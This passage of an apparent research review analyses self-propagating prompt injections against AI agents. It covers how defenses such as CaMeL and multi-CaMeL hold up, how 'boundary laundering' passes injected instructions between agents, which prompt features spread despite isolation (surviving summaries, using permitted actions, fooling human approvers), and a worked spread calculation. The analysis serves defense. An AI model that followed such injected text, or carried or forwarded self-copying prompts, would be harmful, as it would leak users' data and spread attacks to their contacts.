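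The prompt has now reached three more mailboxes without determining any of the assistant's actions. If a colleague's assistant also runs CaMeL, the prompt again spreads only if someone sends it on. If the assistant has no protection, it may forward the prompt to everyone in the colleague's address book. Forwarding the original email by hand has the same effect.

No study has followed a self-propagating prompt through this sequence, but several sources describe parts of it. In 2023, Willison warned that a quarantined model's output could carry the same injection or a modified one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could tamper with the quarantined model's draft and use it to send further injections to the user's coworkers.

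*The LLMbda Calculus* reports a similar result in CaMeL's original evaluation. In a travel task, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack. This looks like a scoring error because CaMeL still controlled the agent's actions, but the quotation would be a successful copy if the quoted text were a self-propagating prompt.

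A stricter policy could require approval for any outgoing message that contains untrusted text. This would interrupt many ordinary replies and summaries, and the person approving them would have to notice any injected prompt. They could easily miss hidden text, such as the white-on-white prompt in Måløy's Word worm.

### When protected agents instruct each other

Untrusted text can also regain influence over agents in a system where every agent is protected. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL. One agent coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to send the same information to an outside email address.

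The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans. The coordinator then put the summary, which contained the injection, into its instructions to the messaging agent. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its planner read the injection as a trusted instruction and added an email to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

In a proposed version of CaMeL called multi-CaMeL, one agent sends another its instructions and its data separately. The receiving agent's planner sees only the instructions, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The data keeps its labels when it moves between agents.

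The researchers compared the designs on AgentDojo tasks split among several agents, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and in none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate copies of CaMeL relied on boundary laundering. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies, so the experiment tested only whether outside text can change the agents' plans.

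The low rate is partly due to the benchmark, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. An attacker who knew how the agents pass work to each other could target that weakness, but would need text that survives summarizing and ends up in another agent's instructions.

Multi-CaMeL covers agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each takes instructions from one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open how to extend it to agents that talk as equals, share memory or pass information in loops. In experiments, self-propagating prompts have spread through such arrangements, including group chats and random meetings between agents.

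### What each kind of defense rewards

If disguising a prompt does not help it carry out a blocked action, its other features should matter more. No study has let prompt variants compete among isolated hosts, so the right-hand column of this table is inference from how the defenses work.

| Feature of a variant | Hosts with only a filter | Hosts with isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the filter misses | Leaves more copies if the host still follows it | No advantage at the blocked action |
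| Survives summarizing or quoting | Helps if hosts rewrite what they pass on | Helps the text leave in permitted messages |
| Uses only permitted actions | Helps if such requests are harder to recognize | Helps, because the checks allow those actions |
| Looks routine to a human approver | Helps only if someone reviews the action | Helps wherever approval lifts a restriction |
| Makes people want to forward it | Helps if the filter misses it | Helps even if no protected agent obeys it |

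Zha and Wang show how much a prompt can do with permitted actions. They changed the permissions of an agent they had infected in earlier tests. Turning off messaging stopped the prompt from spreading but not from persisting on the agent, while turning off file writing stopped it from persisting but not from spreading. Preventing both required turning off both permissions, which left the agent of little use. A permission to send messages covers both the messages the user wanted and those the prompt induced.

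Turning off file writing might favor prompts that spread immediately over those that first save themselves to a file. A rule that lets an assistant write freely to people in the same company might also favor prompts that circulate among colleagues. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues caution against treating internal emails as safe, because an attacker could use one to get a coworker to approve a sensitive action.

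Requiring human approval would instead favor prompts that ask for something a tired user approves every day, such as a reply that quotes the original message. In his 2023 proposal, Willison expected users to start clicking "OK" as fast as possible if an assistant kept asking, and Meta also lists blind confirmation as a way its rule can fail. Getting such a request approved resembles evading a filter, except that the text has to mislead a person.

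A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how forwarding could become important. Suppose that a copy reaching an unprotected host leads to an average of three more deliveries. A copy reaching a protected host leads to only 0.2, because users occasionally forward or quote it. If a share p of hosts has isolation and the two kinds of host mix evenly, each delivery leads to

3 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p

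further deliveries. When 80% of hosts have isolation, the result is 0.76, and the prompt dies out. A better disguise leaves this number unchanged. But if a variant is interesting enough for users of protected hosts to forward it 0.6 times on average, the result is 1.08, and the variant keeps spreading.

If protected hosts never passed the text on, isolation on two-thirds of hosts would stop growth. With an average of 0.2 deliveries from each protected host, the threshold rises to about 71%, and with 0.6 it rises to about 83%. If people forwarded the text more than once on average, it would spread like a chain letter even if every host had isolation. Isolation would then limit only the harm the text did, not its spread.

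A filter can reduce the number of prompts carried this way by removing those it recognizes from emails and summaries. It would also make disguise useful again, because a disguised prompt would stay in the message. Combining isolation with filtering should therefore reduce total spread but leave some pressure toward evasion.

### Lost usefulness and mistakes in the policies

The usual objection to isolation is that it prevents agents from doing useful work. Agents can't fully plan some requests in advance. To complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, for example, an agent has to read the list before it knows which tools it needs. If other people can add to the list, the agent also has to let their text influence what it does.

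Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. Most failures occurred because the program couldn't respond to information that emerged while it was running. Sometimes a specialist returned data for the wrong date or machine, and the coordinator's program continued to use it.

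For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. With Multi-CaMeL, the loss grew by another 0.85 points for these two and by 3.2 on average. This supports the reply that better models will write better plans and lose less, although the trend wasn't perfectly regular and 13.4 points is still a large loss.

CaMeL also takes more computation. On the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than filters and defensive prompts, because it writes a program, runs it in a restricted interpreter, sometimes rewrites it after an error, and calls the quarantined model.

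Not every job requires so much freedom. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email assistant should rarely choose its actions based on a stranger's email, so planning in advance wouldn't make it less useful for most requests. A company could also isolate only the actions that help a prompt spread, such as sending messages and changing an agent's standing instructions.

Under Zha and Wang's defense, an agent that has read untrusted text can't message other agents or outside systems until a process outside the model clears it. They report that legitimate work continued in their tests, but they tried the defense on only one agent framework and haven't published how much delay it adds. Applied literally to an email assistant, the rule would require clearance for every reply to a stranger.

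Policies can also be wrong. If the user's policy lists an attacker's address as trusted, CaMeL will send data there without asking the user. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that the interpreter can also leave a trusted label on a variable whose value depended on an untrusted condition. Multi-CaMeL shares this flaw because it uses the same interpreter. Selection could favor prompts that exploit such a mistake, but fixing it would remove their advantage all at once, however they were worded.

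CaMeL also applies its policies to only one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the agent's plan omits the approval, CaMeL may not block it until the last step, after a long investigation. The paper's system checks the whole plan before it runs and, if the plan breaks a policy, sends it back to the planner for repair. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

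### Harmful answers and unprotected hosts

An injection can still alter a protected agent's answer. For example, an injection in a calendar could change the text of a schedule the user is sending to their boss, even if the plan fixes the recipient. Meta also says its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's response. Control over the answer may be enough for a self-propagating prompt to spread, since the answer can carry the prompt to another host or persuade a person to pass it on.

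OpenAI replies that limiting the consequences of manipulation is worthwhile because some of it will succeed, which is also the point of its comparison with a customer-support worker. Its example is a 2025 injection that looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. The injection worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests with one particular user request.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) applies this to coding agents. If text in a code repository tells an agent to install unapproved software and turn off a security test, the agent may propose the change, but separate rules stop it from putting it into use. OpenAI concedes that the agent may still waste time or suggest something harmful.

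This is a strong argument for isolation when the attacker wants a particular action, such as stealing money. The argument is weaker when the attacker wants the prompt to copy itself, because a control that stops a proposed change from taking effect may leave the proposal where other coding agents can read it. OpenAI similarly points out that requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't stop the agent from disclosing customer data by another permitted route.

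Adoption is a more immediate problem, as the unused controls in *AgentWorm* showed. Even wide adoption could leave groups of unprotected hosts that mostly contact each other. In the calculation with 80% isolation, the prompt died out because the hosts mixed evenly. In a company where only half the hosts had isolation and most messages stayed internal, each delivery would lead to about 1.6 more, and the prompt could keep spreading there unchanged.
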